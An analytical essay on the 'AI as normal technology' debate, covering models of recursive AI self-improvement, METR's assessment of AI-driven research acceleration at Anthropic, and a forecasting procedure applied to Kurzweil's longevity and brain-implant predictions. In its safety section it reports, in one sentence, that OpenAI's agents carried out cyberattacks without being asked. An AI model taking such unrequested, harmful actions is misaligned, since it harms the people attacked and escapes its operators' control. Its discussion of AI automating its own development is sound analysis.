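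The journalist Derek Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but thinks AI's self-improvement could prove it wrong. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If he is right, a technology would still affect people when they use it, but its use might not keep spreading at the old pace. The evidence that it will comes from only a few earlier technologies.

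### The case against "normal"

The blogger oliviahelens makes a broader case in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), and most of it would hold even if AI never improved itself. The blogger grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that slow adoption results from how institutions work and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. On this view, a change could take fifty years and still alter human life more than any earlier technology did.

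Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they count electricity as a normal technology and expect AI to matter as much. To that extent, the two sides disagree only about the word "normal". Their substantive disagreement is over the blogger's claim that AI belongs in a class of its own because it does some of the thinking, while earlier technologies gave human minds better tools. The blogger adds that an argument from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen. That is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as certain, but not a reason to think AI in particular will break it.

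The blogger would compare AI's speed of adoption with that of search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered similar claims from other critics. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, but they reply that this counts only curious early users, because the next 100 million took about a year. That slowdown didn't last, and ChatGPT later reached 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI feels faster because people used to have years to watch a new technology get cheaper before deciding whether to buy it, and now they have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

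A person can start using a chatbot much as she started using a smartphone. But a hospital that wants AI to change how it treats patients has to reorganise, as factories did, and the speed of smartphone adoption is a poor guide to how long that takes.

The blogger also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. On that view, any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. Garry Kasparov made a similar argument about chess after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they beat the best computers. But the blogger says the human stopped adding anything around 2013.

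Narayanan and Kapoor reply that huge amounts of fast calculation help in chess but in few real tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger says both predictions are already failing, citing an extrapolation in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027 and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates. But matching the best forecasters would not mean outperforming them, and people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests. Both predictions are still open, and they are useful because other people can check them.

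On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because it would make too many errors to be good business. The blogger answers that companies in a race have reasons to release systems they can't fully control. The cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked support the blogger's argument, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent them. But the attacks don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for outside controls, which partly responds to the same danger.

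### Where the two camps agree

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three people who wrote *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology, or nearly so, until strong AGI exists, and that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all".

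None of the five expected it before 2029. They would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. But the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about where strong AGI could come from. *AI 2027* argues that a company could build it by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. Both say that a rapid rise in capabilities would be dangerous if a company kept it secret, and both call for companies to report what their latest systems can do.

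### When a loop speeds up

AI that improves AI does not automatically improve faster and faster. The result depends on how much better the software gets for a given amount of research. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it does in a day on a fixed stock of computers. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose each doubling of E brings r doublings of S:

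S = E^r

If AI supplies all the effort, E grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| Doublings of quality per doubling of effort (r) | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
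| 0.5 | 2 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10 months | just under 6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | just over 3 years |

If doubling effort exactly doubles quality (r = 1), growth is exponential. Kurzweil's simple model from 2001 assumes this relationship. If quality more than doubles (r > 1), progress accelerates until the formula breaks down. At r = 1.25, the formula gives infinite quality in less than eight years, so some physical limit would have to slow progress before then. If quality less than doubles (r < 1), AI can keep improving itself forever, but each doubling of quality takes longer than the last.

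Diminishing returns do not by themselves put r below 1. In chips, transistor density still doubled about five times for each doubling in the number of researchers, so r was about 5. This did not lead to runaway growth, because chips could not supply the additional researchers.

The estimates for AI are rough. The technologist Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues also judged in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. Both judgements concern AI as it was then, and the loop can get stronger if AI takes over more of the research.

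### One task left over

The table assumes that AI does everything. Suppose it can do only a share p of the work, and does that share s times as fast as people can. If people have to do the rest at their old speed, and no part can start before the previous one ends, research speeds up by:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 5 times as fast. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, research becomes about 9 times as fast, and the limit is 10 times. At that limit, better software no longer adds to the research effort. Even with an r of 1.25, each doubling of quality would then take about 1.7 times as long as the last, whereas with full automation each would take less time than the last.

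The last few per cent of the work therefore matter most. Raising AI's share from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speedup from 10 to 100 times, and removing the last human task removes this limit. Narayanan expects people to keep doing essential work between tasks that is too hard to specify, such as noticing that an experiment answers the wrong question. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will learn to do that too.

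Scarce computing power has a similar effect. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and an idea may wait months for a free computer. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of AI's work multiplied by the computing power available for experiments. With a fixed number of computers, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If r were 1.25, each doubling would take about 23 per cent longer than the last. If companies kept adding computers at an exponential rate, software would eventually improve at a steady exponential rate too. That rate could be very fast, but it would depend on how quickly people built data centres and chip factories.

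Better software might also let researchers learn more from small experiments, which would ease the shortage. The square root is only an illustration, since nobody knows exactly how far clever researchers can make up for having too few computers.

### Inside Anthropic

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Nothing had reached the index's highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

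Narayanan replied that automating tasks is different from making faster progress. He said many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code and ship somewhat faster, but the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects the same as Claude's share rises towards 100 per cent. He added that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

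An independent experiment gives his view some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have since overtaken the one the agents used. Narayanan himself gives little weight to such limitations in AI agents, because developers may soon overcome them.

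Newer evidence points the other way. METR, which measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing staff and examining data on unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of estimates. The benchmark-based estimates use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

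| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmarks, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmarks, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmarks, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.2 without additional help from AI, and AI raised it by about two-thirds, from 1.2 to 2. METR's central figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. The figures exclude any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

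The tests also cover only work that a person or a program can easily grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR warned that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated, and that Anthropic could have understated its earlier progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the visit and was not confident in that conclusion.

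Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to METR's close ties with the industry and to the share sale Anthropic was preparing. METR took no payment for the work, and not all of its conclusions were flattering to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold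 for automated research.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than benchmarks show. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and faster employees do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

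Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI made half of the research work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the other half, the formula for a leftover task gives an overall speed of 1.85 times the original. Such a split would turn a large gain for individuals into a moderate one for a company, but nobody has shown that the work divides this way.

Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could accomplish. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

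The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's report as a warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Underestimates like this are a good reason to expect AI to take over research sooner than most experts thought. They don't show that self-improvement will sustain itself, because research can also speed up when more effort goes into it, even if each unit of effort yields no more than before.

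### Iron, railways and AI

The policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but gives his own views, doubts that the acceleration breaks with history. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more or better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Weak recursion is common. For example, metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball knows of no example of strong recursion.

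He sees METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually did the specifying. He also points out that running AI models, including Anthropic's assistants, takes computing power, just as training them does. All the leading companies have greatly expanded their capacity to run models, so part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may have come from buying more computers to run it.

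This makes railways a better comparison than electricity for AI research as it works now. But the two kinds of recursion are ends of a scale. If people still do half the work, AI can at most double the pace of research. If they do 1 per cent, research could go up to a hundred times as fast, although recursion would still be weak by Ball's definition. Railways never came close to that, because people kept designing the engines and choosing the routes.

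Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks strong recursion could be near. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he expected that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a smaller model. Frontier models could take longer because they cost far more and depend on a lot of human work. A small demonstration would show that strong recursion is possible, but not that AI could make progress faster than the people who now build frontier models.

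### Faster research and a faster world

Even if AI research became a self-sustaining loop, it would still be uncertain how fast the rest of life would change. Mounk remembers someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. California still had a housing crisis in 2026. Better robots would help with construction, but builders also need land, permission and money.

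Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. In law, competition between opposing sides can cancel out the gain. If both can write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer. A thousandfold improvement in AI would not change this unless courts changed how they work.

Strong AGI could avoid some of these delays. A company could use it without first redesigning the work, because a system that learns like an able employee could start in an existing job. New companies built around AI could also take customers from old ones that were slow to change. This would break with the history of factories, and it would happen soonest where customers are free to switch and the work is done on a computer. Laws could still require a human doctor or judge, and physical processes such as the setting of concrete would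 still take time.

The feedback loop therefore supports I. J. Good's and Vernor Vinge's forecasts more directly than Kurzweil's. Their intelligence explosion requires only machines that design better machines. Kurzweil's merger of people with machines also requires devices that work safely in living brains, and people who want them. Very capable AI could help design the devices, but improving software does not make people accept them. An intelligence explosion could make the merger less likely if, as Vinge feared, machines far surpassed people before the devices were ready.

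### What would change a fair mind

An uneventful year should change opinions little, because both camps expect one. Suppose that Narayanan and Kapoor's view gave an ordinary-looking 2027 a 90 per cent chance, and *AI 2027* gave it 70 per cent. Someone who began with 50 per cent confidence in each view would move to only 56 per cent in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Results inside AI companies would provide more evidence about the research loop. If Claude came to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research and progress stayed at about twice its old pace, Narayanan would look right about the human bottleneck. If progress kept accelerating after the company stopped adding computers and staff, the loop would probably be sustaining itself, since better software would be the main input still growing. Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on many more papers would also help. If the original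 authors accepted most of the results, the remaining human share of research would look much smaller.

The spread of AI through ordinary life needs its own tests. A comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A harder test would be whether a hospital or tax office could use AI to replace its old systems and reorganise its work within a year, without a large team of consultants. A few such cases could reflect unusually good managers, but if ordinary hospitals and tax offices did this routinely, electricity would no longer be a good guide to how AI spreads. If models kept improving for another five years and these institutions still took a decade to change, the historical pattern would have held in its hardest test so far.

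## How a realistic forecast is made, with life extension as the example

None of the critics who want to start from technology in use sets out a complete method, but their advice adds up to a procedure with seven steps:

1. Describe what people use now, who uses it and what it does for them. This is Edgerton's advice.
2. Separate invention, innovation and diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for AI.
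3. Find the slowest step. Demirer and colleagues did this for software, where human reviewing and testing held up releases.
4. Name who decides and who pays. Horner complains that Kurzweil's forecasts devalue human choice, and Sarosiek asks who would get the benefits.
5. Give a range. Modis attaches margins of error to his ceilings, and demographers such as Sanderson and Scherbov, in *Putting Oeppen and Vaupel to Work*, forecast death rates as probabilities.
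6. Keep some probability for a break in the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor do so when they admit that self-improving AI could prove them wrong.
7. Say what observation would change the forecast. Narayanan did this when he described the personal assistant that would change his mind.

Kurzweil's forecast about ageing is a good example to use because its date is close and governments publish the relevant figures every year.

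### What escape velocity requires

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In his 2024 book, quoted in Hopewell's *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (2026), Kurzweil predicted that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it by around 2030. His current date is 2032. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), his own goal is never to die.

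To state the condition exactly, let e(x, t) be the average number of years left to people aged x in year t. People of that age have reached escape velocity if:

e(x + 1, t + 1) ≥ e(x, t)

Life expectancy at birth can rise quickly without bringing this any closer. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that American life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024, but remaining life expectancy at 65 rose by only 0.2 years. The largest part of the gain at birth came from fewer deaths by unintentional injury, which include most drug overdose deaths. Preventing a fatal overdose at 30 raises life expectancy at birth because it adds decades to one life, but it doesn't help people who are already 70 live longer.

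*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the average years of life remaining at each age if death rates stayed at 2024 levels. The last column of this table shows how fast medicine would have to raise those figures to keep people's remaining years from falling as they age.

| Age | Years remaining | Years remaining five years later in life | Gain needed per year |
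|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 0.90 years |
| 65 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 0.74 years |
| 80 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 0.54 years |

The gains are smaller than a full year because 65-year-olds who reach 70 have already avoided some of the deaths that lower the average at 65. Kurzweil's "one year per year" is therefore a little stricter than necessary.

Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, defined the threshold by death rates. A person's risk of dying rises with age, and de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, put the increase at about 10 per cent per year of age over the range in which most people die. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by the same percentage each year, the two effects would cancel. In symbols, with g for the rise with age and r for the fall over time:

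yearly risk = A × e^(gx − rt)

With each year a person lives, x and t both increase by one, so the risk is multiplied by e^(g − r). It stays the same when r equals g. In recent American figures, the death rate at ages 75 to 84 is 2.4 times the rate at 65 to 74. This is a rise of about 9 per cent per year of age, roughly in line with de Grey's 10 per cent.

People would still die after reaching this threshold. About 4.3 per cent of Americans aged 75 to 84 die each year. A person whose risk stayed at that level would live another 23 years on average, with an even chance of dying within 16 years. De Grey expected much longer lives because he thought treatments would keep improving and reach some people before they became frail. He guessed that the first person to live to 1,000 would be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150.

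### How fast people have gained so far

In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found that the highest national life expectancy had risen steadily by about three months per year for 160 years, repeatedly passing limits that experts had announced. Kurzweil's forecast requires a rise four times as fast, but the rate did not increase in the computer age.

Demographers disagree about whether life expectancy has kept rising even in a straight line. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, say that it has. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* finds that the pace has varied, and that progress against heart disease added years more slowly than earlier progress against infections had. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined Hong Kong, the United States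 and the eight longest-lived countries. According to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, life expectancy in the longest-living populations had risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990.

Olshansky's team called radical life extension implausible in this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing itself. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* defines "radical" as life expectancy rising at the twentieth century's pace of about three years per decade. Kurzweil predicts more than three times the pace that Olshansky already considers implausible. But Olshansky's earlier ceiling looks weak. In 1990 he thought average life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85 years, but Arias and colleagues put it at 85.8 for Asian Americans in 2024. Asian Americans are one group, not a whole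 country, and many are immigrants, who tend to be healthier than average.

The two sides may partly be describing different places. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from about 100 days to 55 for men and from about 72 to 35 for women. In the record-holding regions, however, gains held fairly steady at around two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, with no sign of a limit or of acceleration.

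Progress at older ages matters most to Kurzweil's claim, and it has been slow. A 65-year-old American could expect 13.9 more years of life in 1950 and 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about four weeks per year. Escape velocity at that age requires a gain of about nine months per year. In Western Europe in the 2010s, the chance of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate it would take about 50 years to halve, while de Grey's threshold requires it to halve about every seven years.

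Much of the past rise in life expectancy came from preventing deaths among the young, and few of those deaths remain to be prevented. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, they expect each year's babies to outlive the previous year's by 0.22 to 0.29 years, down from 0.46 for people born between 1900 and 1938. More than half of the slowdown comes from ages under five. Some of their methods have been too pessimistic in the past, but when they doubled the predicted fall in death rates for Switzerland, the gain per birth year was still only 0.32 years, compared with 0.52 for the earlier group.

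### From a molecule to a longer life

Older people now stay alive mostly through drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, cancer treatment, and giving up smoking. Heart disease and cancer still cause 42 per cent of American deaths. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because the people it saved would soon become vulnerable to something else. Olshansky compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster as people get older. Escape velocity therefore almost certainly requires treatments for ageing itself.

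AI is already speeding up the invention of drugs. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, covered 200 million. Chemists can use a protein's shape to help design a molecule that sticks to it, but they can't tell from the shape what the molecule will do to a person over twenty years.

Testing comes next, and it is slow. An industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020 found that a drug took 10.5 years on average to get from its first test in people to US approval, and that only 7.9 per cent of drugs succeeded.

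| Stage | Average time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, first evidence that it works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

At that pace, a drug entering phase 1 today would reach patients in 2037. A drug that doctors can prescribe in 2032 would normally have to be in phase 2 or even phase 3 already.

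Drugs designed with AI may do better than these averages. A 2024 study found that 80 to 90 per cent of them had passed phase 1 and about 40 per cent had passed phase 2, though few had reached phase 2. If those rates held and success rates in the later stages stayed the same, about 18 per cent would reach patients, more than twice the usual share. The best-known example is rentosertib. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, people with a fatal lung disease who took the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was very small and the drug treats a lung disease, not ageing. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch.

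Kurzweil would avoid the delay by replacing most of the testing with simulation. Hopewell quotes his prediction that biological simulators will produce evidence of safety and effectiveness "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require". His date depends on this assumption more than any other. Kean, reviewing the book for The American Scholar, objects that a drug still has to be tried on living creatures however good it looks on a computer. A simulator could in principle become so accurate that regulators stopped asking for such trials, but to show that it predicts ageing correctly, its makers would have to compare its predictions with how people have aged.

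The slowest step is therefore probably proving that a treatment makes people live longer. Suppose a drug cuts death rates by 10 per cent, about as much as de Grey's threshold requires each year. A trial that gives it to half the participants needs about 2,800 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the trial enrolls 20,000 Americans aged 65 to 74, reaching that many deaths takes nearly seven years.

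A much stronger drug could be tested faster. If it halved death rates, about 65 deaths would be enough to show the effect, and a trial with 2,000 people could finish in two and a half years, although doctors would still want to know about side effects that take longer to appear. Halving death rates at every age would make up for about seven years of ageing, so researchers would then need another equally good treatment within the next seven years, and another after that.

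### Who decides and who pays

Regulators decide what evidence a new drug needs. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would let computer models replace some of the animal tests it requires for antibody drugs, but it did not offer to drop trials in people. The FDA normally approves drugs for particular diseases, so a company that wants to sell a drug for ageing also has to persuade it that ageing is something a drug can be approved to treat.

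Investors will fund invention, but trials of old, cheap drugs are much harder to finance. Hopewell cites an estimate that investors put about $8.5 billion into longevity companies in 2024. Researchers designed a trial called TAME to find out whether metformin, a diabetes pill, delays several diseases of old age in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 over six years. In 2025, ten years after the researchers discussed it with the FDA, the trial was still short of money. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company could recover the cost of the trial.

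Kurzweil says the diligent and informed will escape ageing first, and national averages can't refute a forecast about such a small group. Differences in lifespan by income are a useful check, because rich people, though not always diligent, can buy the best care and advice available. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues compared American tax records with deaths between 2001 and 2014. Men in the richest 1 per cent lived 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1 per cent, and for women the gap was 10.1 years.

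Over those years, life expectancy in the richest 5 per cent rose by 2.3 years for men and 2.9 for women, or about 0.2 years per year. That is far below the 0.9 years per year needed to keep a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy from falling. In the poorest 5 per cent, it rose by 0.3 years for men and hardly at all for women. If the rich reached escape velocity, most other people could be decades behind. De Grey feared that restricting life-extension treatments to people who could afford them would lead to violence.

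### Brain implants and nanorobots

The same questions are quicker to answer for Kurzweil's brain-linking robots. Well over 100,000 people have deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. Probably a few hundred people at most in 2026 have implants that read their brain signals to control a computer. Elon Musk's Neuralink said in January that 21 people had joined its trials. They are mostly paralysed people who want to move a cursor, type or speak through a machine.

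Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes, which a surgical robot inserts through a hole in the skull. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If that trend continues, as Kurzweil's method assumes, reaching even 1 per cent of the 100 billion neurons he counts in the brain would take about 20 more doublings, or 140 years. His timeline of the 2030s would require the number to grow much faster than this.

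Kurzweil expects nanorobots to connect the brain to computers. The nearest existing device is probably Synchron's mesh of electrodes, which surgeons thread through the jugular vein into a large vein in the brain. This avoids opening the skull, but nanorobots would have to work in capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Mediafax notes that researchers are studying tiny devices that could carry drugs to particular parts of the body, but nobody has shown that such a device can power itself inside a human capillary, read neurons and send the signals out.

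Kurzweil imagines billions of these robots. If one in a million got stuck, a billion robots would block a thousand blood vessels. A paralysed patient might reasonably accept some risk of a stroke to be able to speak again, but a regulator would be much less willing to allow that risk for a healthy person who wants to think faster.

### Two forecasts for 2035

If remaining life expectancy at 65 in the United States keeps rising at its average pace since 1950, it will reach about 20.6 years in 2035. It could instead stagnate, as it nearly did in the 2010s, or rise as fast as life expectancy in Oeppen and Vaupel's record-holding countries, which would bring it to about 22.4 years. A range of 19.5 to 22.5 years covers both possibilities.

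Laplace's rule provides a starting point for estimating the chance of a break. Oeppen and Vaupel's line covers 160 years, or about 18 periods of nine years, and life expectancy did not rise by a year per year in any of them. The rule therefore gives a probability of one in twenty for the nine years to 2035. AI is a reason to raise that estimate, but trials take a long time, so 5 per cent still seems fair, though another forecaster could defend 1 or 10 per cent.

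| | Kurzweil's forecast for 2035 | Forecast by the critics' procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | The most diligent people reached escape velocity around 2032 | Americans aged 65 have about 20.6 years left (range 19.5 to 22.5); a 5% chance that some identifiable group has reached escape velocity |
| Assumption | Simulated biology replaces most trials by about 2030, and its results hold in people | Death rates among older people keep falling at roughly their past pace, and treatments still need years of human trials |
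| Brains | Nanorobots have begun to link healthy people's brains to the cloud | Between 1,000 and 100,000 people have implants that read brain signals, nearly all because of a serious disability; under a 1% chance of links by nanorobot |
| Assumption | Somebody solves power, communication and safety inside capillaries within a few years | Surgeons still place the electrodes, and regulators still require a medical reason |

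Even some people who share Kurzweil's hopes give later dates than he does. Hopewell reports that de Grey now sees about an even chance of longevity escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. In 2004 de Grey thought effective treatments were at least 25 years away and could take 100.

De Grey also proposed a good early sign of progress, which was to treble the remaining life of long-lived mice that had already reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan. He thought this was likely within ten years with enough funding, but more than twenty have passed and nobody has reported it. The closest results have come from resetting chemical marks on the DNA of old cells, a method *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* includes among its reasons for optimism. In a 2024 experiment, this roughly doubled the remaining life of very old mice, but only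 added about ten weeks. A trebling in middle-aged mice, repeated by a second laboratory, would justify raising the 5 per cent considerably, and a human trial in which a drug halved deaths from all causes would justify raising it much further.

A change would take longer to show up in national death rates, and a single good year is weak evidence of one. The American death rate at ages 25 to 34 fell by 15.9 per cent in 2024, faster than de Grey's threshold, as the country recovered from an unusually deadly period. At ages 75 to 84, the rate fell by 1.9 per cent. If the rate for people over 65 in a rich country fell by more than 5 per cent a year for three years, without a recent epidemic to recover from, the forecast in the table would probably be too low.

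### What the procedure gets right and wrong

The procedure revealed that Kurzweil's forecast requires regulators to accept simulated evidence within a few years, and that it applies to a select group he has not defined well enough for anyone to check. The procedure also produced a forecast of numbers that an official will publish, so anyone can check that forecast in 2036 or 2037 without deciding what Kurzweil meant.

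But every step before the sixth biases the forecast towards the past. Present use is easy to describe, and obstacles seem numerous until someone tries to remove them. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s, many people thought death rates could hardly fall further because medicine had nearly eliminated infectious diseases. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large gains. A forecaster who followed the procedure in 1965 would probably have predicted too little progress. The error would have been modest because life expectancy kept rising at about the same pace, but the procedure may fail badly when change is fast.

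The sixth step, keeping some probability for a break, is also the vaguest, because the procedure does not specify how much. Counting periods in the history of life expectancy gave one in twenty. Someone who thinks AI will determine the outcome could start instead from the three general-purpose technologies, for which the same rule gave one in five. That is the chance that AI breaks the old pattern of slow change. Only some such breaks would lead to escape velocity by 2035, and nobody knows what share. The choice of history can easily affect the forecast more than all the work on trials and death rates.

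A forecaster can at least write down her probability in advance and do the same for other technologies. If she gives each of twenty unrelated breaks from past trends a 5 per cent chance, about one should happen. If five happen, she has been relying too heavily on the past.
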